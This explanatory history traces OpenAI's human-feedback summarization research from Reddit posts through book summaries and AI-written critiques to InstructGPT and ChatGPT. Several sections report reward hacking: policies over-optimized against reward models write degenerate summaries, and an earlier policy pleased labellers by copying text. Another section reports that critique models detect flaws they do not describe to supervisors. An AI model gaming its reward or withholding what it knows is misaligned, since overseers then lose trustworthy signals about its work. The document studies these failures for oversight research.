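It also kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Labellers tend to prefer longer summaries because they can cover more, so a policy can get better ratings simply by writing up to the limit. If the references had been much shorter than the policy's summaries, nobody could have separated the effects of quality and length. Even with the limit, the policies wrote near the top of the range, but their summaries overlapped enough in length with the references to correct for the effect of length.

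### Teaching the labellers what to look for

Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary.

Before writing instructions, the researchers and a few labellers compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements. New labellers then went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison, so labellers had less to gain from taking shortcuts.

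Before seeing the post, a labeller read each summary and wrote down what she took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that she might have missed after reading the post. She then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident she was that one summary was better than the other. Between 10% and 20% of her comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labellers and show them where they differed. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held office hours, and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. They dismissed the weakest performers.

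They also switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches between rounds. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this because it leaves time to check the labels and makes software bugs easier to isolate.

The labellers had come to agree with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. On comparisons between summaries from one supervised model, the subset with the most researcher labels, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the reward model's whole training data, the estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was 73%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because choosing between two summaries gives 50% agreement by chance. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between labellers and researchers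 rose from about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 on the subset and 0.46 overall, while agreement between researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46.

Much disagreement remained, partly because of the task itself. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison because it preferred having more comparisons to having more reliable labels. Its attempts to discard doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

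### Results, and the comparison nobody ran

The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on this feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A feedback policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Labellers gave its summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

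To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labeller's choice from the source of each summary and the difference in length between the two, then set that difference to zero. The feedback policies' lead over the references fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger policy preferred about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size, and the rest reflects quality as these labellers judged it. The labellers again came from the team's own pool, but they agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on these evaluations, so the result is harder to dismiss than the one from 2019.

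Training on Reddit also carried over to news. The larger feedback policy had never trained to summarize an article, yet its news summaries scored 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same posts and 5.40 for one trained on the news references. Its summaries were little more than half as long as the references. Lead-3, the baseline that the policy's predecessor had compared poorly with, still scored higher than all three models.

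The project was expensive. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. With the same budget, a developer could have paid the same well-trained people to write excellent summaries and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison needed this baseline but said it would have cost too much.

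The gap between 61% and 43% has two possible sources. The feedback policy learned by a different method, and it also benefited from a great deal of careful human work, whereas the supervised model learned to imitate summaries by unpaid Reddit users, who often write them badly. The researchers replied that learning from comparisons is more likely to extend to tasks where good examples take great skill or time to produce. That seems plausible, and the simulated robot's backflip is an example, but nearly anyone who can judge a summary of a Reddit post can also write one.

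In another experiment, the researchers drew many summaries from the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally. The improvement therefore seems to have come more from the reward model, and the human judgments it was trained on, than from the method used to optimize against it.

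### Training too hard against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the model's scores stopped reflecting human preferences. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, lowering the KL penalty to let some drift further from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

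Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The most heavily optimized policy used nearly the same words to summarize posts about a wish to learn gymnastics, a password left on a work computer and a set of old scars. People in its summaries "stubbornly postponees" things, and the summaries end with pleas for help in misspelled slang, though a reader can still make out roughly what each post was about.

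Tests of the finished reward models suggest how this could happen. The models scored summaries that labellers had improved above the originals almost as often as other people preferred them, and the larger model scored the original above a version with the characters' roles reversed 97% of the time. But it undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter, choosing them a little under two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for people. The smaller model often gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than seek advice. Most of the training posts did ask for advice, so ending with a plea for help was usually a fair sign of a good summary. Hard optimization may have led to summaries that always ended this way.

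Selecting summaries for high ROUGE scores also leads to over-optimization. Quality rises and then falls, as it does with human feedback, but it peaks sooner and at a much lower level.

### Measuring the failure without people

Plotting over-optimization with human labellers is expensive because the differences between policies are small and each point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The prompts were general instructions that OpenAI's customers had sent to its models, so the task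 was no longer summarization.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The coefficient α sets how fast quality first improves, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, a gain of 1 point, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. For best-of-n, d = 2 means taking the best of about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

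Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring for supervising strong models with weaker ones, though the test covered only two policy sizes. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

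They also asked whether simple noise could explain the curve. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount. Choosing answers with high scores then yields half the improvement that the scores indicate, because the other half comes from the error. In that case, more optimization would always bring some real gain. But the gold score fell, so either the errors did not behave this way or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

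The failure persists with larger models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and again found that performance can level off or decline past a certain amount of optimization. Its new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The paper compares the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve with only a noisy comparison as a guide.

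*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimization, with smaller gains from each round. This weakens the case for the batch-by-batch remedy of 2020, though the remedy can still help. The survey also reports that over-optimization affects methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

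### What the researchers learned about oversight

A sceptic could say that these experiments taught little about alignment. Anyone who had run a labelling project knew that instructions, pay and supervision affect the results, and researchers had already seen models exploit ROUGE. The objection has some force because much of the improvement in 2020 came from managing people well. The team also said that its labelling was expensive and took a lot of researchers' time.

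But the copying episode showed, as the games had not, that a policy can satisfy its labellers almost completely while failing at the task its developers intended, without any deception by the policy or any obvious sign in the ratings. The researchers discovered this because Reddit posts are short and they could read them themselves. If the texts had been too long or too technical for them, a 96% preference over human writers would have looked like a great success.

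Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers to match the researchers' own judgments, which works only when the researchers are the better judges. They noted that this would probably be wrong for tasks where people disagree about what counts as good behaviour, and recommended involving the people the technology affects. The method also doesn't help when nobody on the team can tell a good answer from a bad one.

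The gold-model experiments exclude this problem by design, because they measure how far a reward model strays from its labeller and assume the labeller is always right. In 2019 the reward model had probably learned its labellers' preferences quite well. The fault was in the preferences, so a more accurate reward model would have produced a summarizer that was better at copying.

Over-optimization was also unusually easy to see in summaries, because the worst policies wrote gibberish. Human ratings fell with quality in the 2020 study, but on a task that people judge less reliably, they might keep rising while the answers got worse. Stiennon and colleagues were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate a model's output, and suggested training AI systems to help.

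## Making the task harder to check: whole books and written critiques

The experiments on short posts hardly tested scalable oversight, because a labeller who doubted a summary could read the post again. OpenAI's researchers tried twice to make summaries harder to check. In 2021 they used texts too long for labellers to read. In 2022 they returned to short texts and looked for flaws that readers tend to miss. In both projects, a model helped people judge the summaries.

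### Cutting a book into a tree

Wu and colleagues trained two models from the GPT-3 family, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, to summarize novels. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so they could not read a novel in one go. Paying labellers to read whole novels would also have been expensive.

The team wrote a program that cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at paragraph or chapter breaks. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text. At higher levels the program joins up to eight summaries at a time, until a single summary of the whole book remains. An average book had about 200 passages at the lowest level, about 20 summaries at the next, and usually two more levels above that.

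A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also received its earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit in its context window. One model handled every level, because each task in the tree is to summarize some text.

In its more ambitious general form, recursive task decomposition also has a model decide how to split the task, for example by breaking a report on climate change into questions about food waste and international cooperation. Wu and colleagues split tasks by a fixed rule, as the 2018 experiments on algorithmic puzzles had done. They called it an open question how many natural tasks people can usefully split.

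### *Romeo and Juliet*, level by level

OpenAI published worked examples of the method on a website, including *Romeo and Juliet*. The averages below are calculated from the word counts at each level in Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*.

| Level | Pieces | Total words | Average words per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 | 25,433 | 353 |
| Summaries of sections | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
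| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

To judge the final summary, a labeller would read the seven summaries directly below it. That takes less than three minutes at 250 words a minute, compared with an hour and forty minutes for the play. Anyone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the lines it came from. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists this as an advantage of decomposition, along with being able to summarize books of any length.

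The method that makes this saving can also lead labellers to reward the model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, which above the bottom level consisted of the model's own summaries. In the play, Tybalt kills Mercutio. If the model had wrongly made Romeo the killer in its summary of that scene, a labeller one level up would see only the mistaken summary, and under her instructions she should prefer a summary that repeats the mistake to one that corrects it.

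The researchers knew about this weakness and would have liked labellers to treat the lower summaries as an aid, consulting the original text when something looked wrong. They decided against it because their models had short context windows and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

### What the labels cost

The team trained its models much as Stiennon and colleagues had, with many of the same labellers. For each round, the researchers picked individual tasks from the trees. Labellers either wrote a summary for the chosen task or compared two that the model had written. Reinforcement learning also handled one task at a time, so the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries beneath it.

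Each labelling job, either writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons, took 10 to 15 minutes. When the team later paid people to read and summarize whole books, they needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as a labelling job. The researchers estimated that in the time it took to collect about 100,000 labels, they could have obtained summaries of at most 2,000 different books.

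This comparison assumes one label per reading. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that someone who has read a book could write several summaries of it, although their contractors found it hard to make them distinct. The same reader could also compare many pairs of machine-written summaries, and in the final evaluation the labellers did rate a whole batch after one reading. The saving for comparisons alone was therefore probably well below fiftyfold, though it would still have been large.

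The project also ran an experiment that the 2020 study had skipped because of its cost. The same trained labellers both wrote summaries and compared them, so the researchers could test whether learning from comparisons was better than imitating good examples. Using the 6-billion-parameter model and passages from the openings of books, they found that 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison took 1.8 minutes to collect, against 6.5 minutes for a written summary. These results support the claim that the 2020 gains came partly from the method and not only from better labellers, at least for texts short enough to read.

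### Ratings by people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. The books were too recent to be in the model's original training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, about the average for the human-written ones, and over 15% received a 5. Most of the rest scored lower, and on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. According to the paper's abstract, the model matched human quality for about 5% of books, but the figure in the results is a share of summaries, and the model wrote several for each book.

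Using recent books mattered because the models already knew a lot about older ones. The public-domain samples on OpenAI's website came from books in GPT-3's training data, so the *Romeo and Juliet* example illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence of how well it works. When the model summarized a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names replaced, it rendered "you-know-who" as "Voldemort", although the character had a different name in that version. The researchers also tried to test summaries without human readers by having another model answer questions about a book from its summary, but GPT-3 gave some of the best answers on record with no summary at all.

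These ratings are the strongest feature of the project as an oversight experiment, because people who had read the books rated summaries from a model trained on data from labellers who had not. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, so the training labels would have suggested a better result. Wu and colleagues expected this, because errors accumulate from one level to the next. If, hypothetically, a fact had a 90% chance of surviving each summary intact, it would have a 66% chance of surviving four in a row.

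But nobody could say how much of the shortfall came from relying on supervisors who had not read the books. Measuring this would have required a second model for comparison, trained on the judgments of people who had read them. The team thought training one was probably infeasible with its existing methods, partly because the model would have had to learn from an extremely long text.

### Where the summaries went wrong

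The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters, crediting people with things that others had done and getting relationships wrong. Its summaries also tended to list events without conveying what the story was about, and they dwelt on the earlier parts of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* received an overall score of 2 out of 7. The novel is narrated by Finn, a girl who has died in a crash and watches over the survivors, including her best friend Mo. The model wrote that Mo died in the crash, but later placed her at a wedding. It also wrote that Finn's brother Oz was the brother of Vance, who is really her sister's boyfriend. Someone who had not read the novel might notice the contradiction about Mo, but would have no reason to doubt that Oz and Vance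 were brothers. The two readers gave the summary 3 for coherence, which can be judged without reading the novel, and 1.5 for accuracy.

Some errors came from the decomposition itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues noted a similar difficulty with mystery novels, where a detail that matters at the end may seem too trivial to include when it first appears. They also gave the example of resentment that builds through small signs across many chapters. Each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost.

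They thought a learned way of splitting the task might help with some of these problems, but not all. They had deliberately chosen a hard case, since they believed narrative fiction was the hardest kind of book to summarize. The results fit that belief, as all six nonfiction books in the 40-book test set were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

### Did supervising the upper levels help?

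Wu and colleagues first trained their models to summarize the opening passages of each book, then added the task of merging those summaries into one, and only later drew tasks from the whole tree. On the test books, the large model trained only on the opening stages did about as well as the one trained on the full tree. A further round of training on the full tree made the large model noticeably worse.

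The researchers offered several explanations for why the model got worse with more training, but were not satisfied with any of them. They had hardly tuned the largest models, because of the cost. About two thirds of the training tasks came from the upper levels, although most tasks in a real tree are at the bottom. The input to the upper levels was also poor, and labellers agreed less when they found the summaries they worked from incoherent. Even together, these explanations do not fully account for the decline, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

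This result weakens the project's claim to have tested scalable oversight. The opening stages cover 10 to 13 passages, or roughly 5,000 words, which a labeller can read in about 20 minutes. For nearly all of the supervision that demonstrably helped, a person could therefore have checked the work against the book. The model then applied what it had learned to the rest of the tree. That is useful for anyone who wants cheap summaries of long books, but it is not evidence that people can improve a model by judging work several levels removed from anything they have read.

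### Oversight research or capabilities research?

OpenAI presented the project as part of its work on alignment, calling it "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques." The company said it wanted its ability to evaluate models to grow along with their capabilities.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader found it more interesting as capabilities research than as alignment research, and had assumed that the usual incentives for capabilities research lay behind it. One of the researchers replied that the main point for alignment was the amount of human data. With this method, the amount needed stays the same as books get longer, or grows only logarithmically. If the model merges eight summaries at a time, a book eight times as long needs only one more level of summarizing, which the same trained model can do.

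The reply also explained why more elaborate versions would matter. A better system would let the model ask questions instead of relying on fixed summaries. If a character in chapter two had been left out of the summary of chapter one, the model could ask who he was, and a copy that had read chapter one would answer. Without such methods, the researcher argued, developers whose systems do work too complex for people to assess will judge it by whatever results they can measure. They would judge a plan by whether it scored well when carried out rather than whether it looked good beforehand, which risks the usual problem of systems exploiting the measure.

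Answering the reader's question about motives, the researcher said the project was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, and that in retrospect the team should probably have skipped the simple decomposition and started with more complicated ones. The researcher also conceded that applying a model with a 2,000-token window to whole books was more about capabilities than alignment. For oversight, the researcher thought it would be better to supervise a model working on the longest text it can handle, and interesting decompositions would then need longer windows than GPT-3 had.

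The concession is important because decomposition served two purposes in this project. It let people judge summaries of books they had not read, and it made it possible for a model with a short context window to summarize a whole book. The second would have been useful even to a company with no interest in oversight. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI's Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a developer called the splitting and merging straightforward and had already built something similar. The thread also includes a quote from a company spokesperson who said that OpenAI had no plans to release the book model, which counts somewhat against the idea that the company built it to sell.

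According to the news site DailyAI, a study called FABLES tested several models on summarizing 26 books published in 2023 and 2024, each more than 100,000 tokens long. Claude 3 Opus did particularly well, although people still did better. A model that can take in a whole novel no longer needs the book split into parts, but a labeller still needs 12 hours to read it.

By the end of the exchange, the reader was partly persuaded. The connection made sense to them when they imagined supervising AI systems that pass plans to each other in ordinary language, but that problem seemed closer to summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages in random order.

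### Training a model to find fault

In the books project, the only help labellers had was the lower-level summaries. The next year, Saunders and colleagues tried a more direct kind of help. They trained a model to write critiques, short comments that point out a flaw in a summary, and gave these to people evaluating it.

The work on written critiques used a narrower task than summarizing a whole text. A labeller reads a passage, usually shorter than 2,048 tokens, and asks for a summary of one aspect of it. In one example, the narrator of a story admires a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last words reveal that he is Steve, the hero of the video game *Minecraft*. Asked about the story's setting, the model answered that it took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The model then wrote a new answer that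 placed the kingdom inside *Minecraft*.

The idea depends on a critique being easier to judge than the answer. In the debate paper's notation, the critic supplies a possible objection y to an answer x, and the judge only has to decide whether that objection holds. The team also tested this on four artificial tasks whose answers a program can check. In one, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a long logical formula is true. Confirming that an answer is right means checking every clause, but a critic can show that it is wrong by naming one clause that fails.

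To build the dataset, labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. They usually included a question on a topic the passage did not cover, for which the correct answer is blank. The team trained a model on these, had labellers critique its answers, trained a new model to write both answers and critiques, and then had labellers judge whether its critiques were helpful. It trained a single model on all of these tasks so that any knowledge used to write summaries would also be available for critiquing them.

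### What the critiques added

In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, summaries written by people, and summaries that people had written to mislead, each with an important but subtle flaw. One group saw eight of the model's critiques with every summary, and a control group saw none.

The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws than the control group. For every ten flaws the control group found, the assisted group reported about fifteen, of which around ten came directly from the model's critiques. The assisted labellers therefore found about five themselves, half as many as people who had no help.

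Some of this is harmless, since a labeller who has just read about a flaw doesn't need to find it again. But it also suggests that people rely on the assistant. If a model's critiques consistently missed one kind of error, its users might miss it more often than they would alone.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that when labellers checked the misleading summaries, seeing eight AI-written critiques raised the share of searches in which they found the planted flaw from 27% to 45%. The paper's introduction describes the gain as 50%, but these two figures imply an increase of two thirds. Even with the critiques, labellers missed the planted flaw more often than they found it, which probably matters more than the improvement to a developer worried about models that mislead their supervisors.

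Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though their summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging for oversight, because critiques would stop being useful just when they were needed if models' ability to critique fell behind their ability to write. The pattern on the artificial tasks was similar but less consistent. Large models, unlike small ones, could also use their own critiques to improve their answers. This is useful for making better products as well as for oversight, since the improvement doesn't require a person.

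Someone who used to work with the team wrote an Alignment Forum post about OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, under the same title. The writer considered AI help in noticing subtle problems with AI behaviour a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems, and thought OpenAI's work was probably the best published example of such help.

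### Flaws that the model detected but did not describe

The team also wanted to know whether a model's critiques cover everything the model can detect. It had trained the model to answer a plain yes-or-no question, whether a given summary contains any flaw, and it measured the answer as a probability:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Saunders and colleagues could then compare the model's ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong with the bad ones.

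The models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, and the gap did not appear to shrink as the models grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not put into critiques.

This gap has at least two possible explanations. The worrying one is that the model recognizes a specific error and does not report it, so a human supervisor gets less information than the model could give. The other is that the model has only a general impression that something is wrong. For instance, it may have learned that vague summaries of complicated passages usually leave something out, without being able to say what this one omits. The measurement does not distinguish between these explanations, and the team's wording, "cannot or do not", allows for both.

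In either case, the gap limits the method. People can check a critique because it refers to something in the text, but they cannot check a score of 0.75. A supervisor who accepted such scores would be relying on the model's evaluation of its own work, which oversight is meant to avoid.

### Ten minutes to judge a summary

OpenAI acknowledged the main weakness of the critiques project in its announcement. It said topic-based summarization is "not actually a difficult task" for people, who need only about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary. The models were not more capable than the people they were helping. To learn the limits of assisted evaluation, OpenAI wrote, it would have to work on tasks that are much harder for people to judge.

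By this measure, the critiques project was a step back from the books. A labeller can read the entire passage in ten minutes and then find most flaws if she tries hard enough. The experiment recreated some of the difficulty by planting subtle errors, and the 27% success rate in finding them shows that people overlook things in texts they have read. The critiques helped with inattention, but the experiment did not show whether they would help a labeller who lacks the knowledge to tell a valid criticism from a plausible but mistaken one.

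The easy task had the advantage that the researchers could read the passages themselves and say with some confidence which flaws were real. On a task that nobody at OpenAI could judge, they could have counted the critiques that labellers accepted, but not how many of those were valid. The books project dealt with this problem by paying for 12 hours of reading per book, which it could afford for only 40 books. The critiques experiment measured how many flaws people found, but left open whether a policy trained on the judgments of assisted labellers would write better summaries.

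### Models that were too small

The results may also have been modest because the models were too small. Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and decomposition to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He wrote in 2023 that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He considered this the most persuasive argument against the value of the earlier work, because researchers could have spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models.

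Outside estimates put Curie, the model Christiano had in mind, at about 7 billion parameters, close to the smaller of the two models in the books project. A model a hundred times that size would have about 700 billion parameters, four times as many as the project's larger model. The comparison is rough because Christiano may have been thinking of training cost or general ability instead of parameters. By any of these measures, though, the books project tested recursive oversight on models that he now considers too weak to show much.

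If he is right, the failures of 2021 are poor evidence against recursive task decomposition. A stronger model would probably confuse fewer characters and pass cleaner summaries up the tree, giving labellers at the upper levels something more reliable to judge. But other failures have little to do with model size. A model a hundred times larger that saw only the same passage of *Pride and Prejudice* would still have to guess whether the man was asking for a dance or proposing marriage.

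## Tracing what passed into products

While Wu and colleagues worked on whole books, other members of the team took the method developed on Reddit posts to OpenAI's customers. The summarization work could have reached commercial AI in four ways: through a general training method, people and working practices, public data that other developers use to test their methods, and better summaries.

A product can resemble a research project without being based on it, because developers often arrive at the same idea separately. The evidence that a product was based on the research is stronger when its makers name the research as their starting point, when the same people worked on both, or when the product reuses the project's data or code.

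### From summaries to customers' requests

In 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get a reply. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two researchers from the 2020 summarization project, Long Ouyang explained that people could still get a summary of a news article by showing the model a few other articles with summaries, then adding the new article and "tldr" and letting the model continue the pattern.

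Ouyang said the team had tried human feedback in "narrower domains" in earlier papers to see whether it would work. Some members thought of applying it to GPT-3 as soon as the API launched. Ryan Lowe, the other researcher, said Christiano had written the original proposal. After the 2020 paper, when Christiano thought the method was ready for production, the people applying it to products became a separate team under Lowe.

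That team produced the InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues, who described the models in 2022, wrote that their method followed the 2019 and 2020 papers on style and summarization. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents InstructGPT as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product, and cites the papers on games, Reddit summaries and books as examples of that research. The general method therefore descends from the summarization work, but InstructGPT's training did not use the main idea of the books project, which was to split tasks into smaller ones.

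### What stayed the same and what was new

| Part of the method | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Carried over** | | |
| Human judgments | Comparisons of two summaries | Rankings of four to nine outputs, converted into comparisons |
| Reward model | Supervised model with a new final layer | The same |
| Zero point of the reward | Average score of the reference summaries | Average score of the labellers' own examples |
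| KL penalty | Distance from the supervised model | The same |
| Training algorithm | PPO | PPO |
| Labellers | Trained by the researchers, with a shared chat room | The same, after a screening test |
| **New** | | |
| Task | Summarizing one kind of text | Whatever customers and labellers asked for |
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | Written by Reddit users | Written by hired labellers |
| Size of the reward model | Same as the policy | 6 billion parameters for every policy |
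| Ordinary text during reinforcement learning | None | Mixed in |

The switch to rankings caused a technical problem because the 36 comparisons that come from ranking nine outputs are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each output could affect eight separate training updates, and the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons for a request together, which also meant the reward model had to read only nine outputs instead of 36 pairs.

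Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that developers would avoid a method that cost them performance. They tried raising β, the strength of the KL penalty, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost performance. Instead they added a term to the quantity that training maximizes:

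r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

Everything before γ is the reward from the 2020 work, with x now a customer's request and y the reply. The new symbol z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and the last term rewards the policy for still predicting such text well. Training averages the expression over many requests, replies and pieces of text, and the developers choose γ. The change recovered most of the lost performance, but the models still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two sets of reading questions.

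A testbed with a single task hides the damage that training does to a model's other abilities. In the summarization project, it didn't matter if a model that only summarized Reddit posts became worse at French. The researchers found the problem when they moved to a general product.

The labellers' job also became less well defined. They now had to guess what a customer wanted without seeing how the customer would use the reply, whereas before they had checked a summary against a post. When a request was potentially harmful, they were told to put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. So the reward model learned from judgments that followed a different standard from the final evaluation.

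### What customers preferred, and what they received

Labellers preferred the replies of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

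The training took far less computing than building GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the labellers' wages and the experimental runs, but the team said the total with them included was still a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

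Requests for summaries made up only 4.2% of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset, compared with 45.6% for generating text, 12.4% for open questions and 11.2% for brainstorming. These prompts came from customers trying out the models on a web page called the Playground, not from their finished products. Most of those customers had also come off a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, so the share in commercial use could have been quite different.

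OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for API customers in January 2022. By then, about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT, according to VentureBeat. Leike told Fortune (2022) that customers who had tested the models much preferred them, although the models did slightly worse on some academic tests. These claims come from the company, but customers could still choose the older GPT-3.

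Customer preferences are weaker evidence for RLHF than they seem, because OpenAI did not always use it to train the models it sold. The version of InstructGPT that OpenAI put on its API in January 2021 was trained only on written examples. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI said that the models it was then selling were trained on the same human data as the models in the InstructGPT paper, but with a slightly different method. Christiano later said that text-davinci-002, one of the models sold to API customers, was trained with supervised tuning, and that its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

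The InstructGPT paper offers a cleaner test because it compares the two kinds of training on the same base model. Labellers preferred the final InstructGPT to the model trained only on examples about 73% of the time. Those examples came from hired labellers, not Reddit users, so the comparison avoids one of the main objections to the 2020 results. The two methods still used unequal amounts of labour, with written examples for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000.

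### The step to ChatGPT

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into conversations and added it to the new data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to randomly chosen messages. OpenAI built reward models from the rankings and used PPO to train the policy over several rounds.

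A single project, InstructGPT, thus links the Reddit summaries to ChatGPT, and OpenAI documented both steps. The Reddit data was not carried over. OpenAI's descriptions of the InstructGPT and ChatGPT training sets list customers' prompts, labellers' prompts and conversations, but not the Reddit comparisons.

A weakness from the 2020 work also appeared in ChatGPT, which OpenAI acknowledged was often wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough, and over-optimization, for which it cited the 2020 summarization paper and the work of Gao and colleagues. The length limits that researchers had used for Reddit posts would not have worked for a chatbot, because the right length of an answer depends on the question.

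### People, labellers and software

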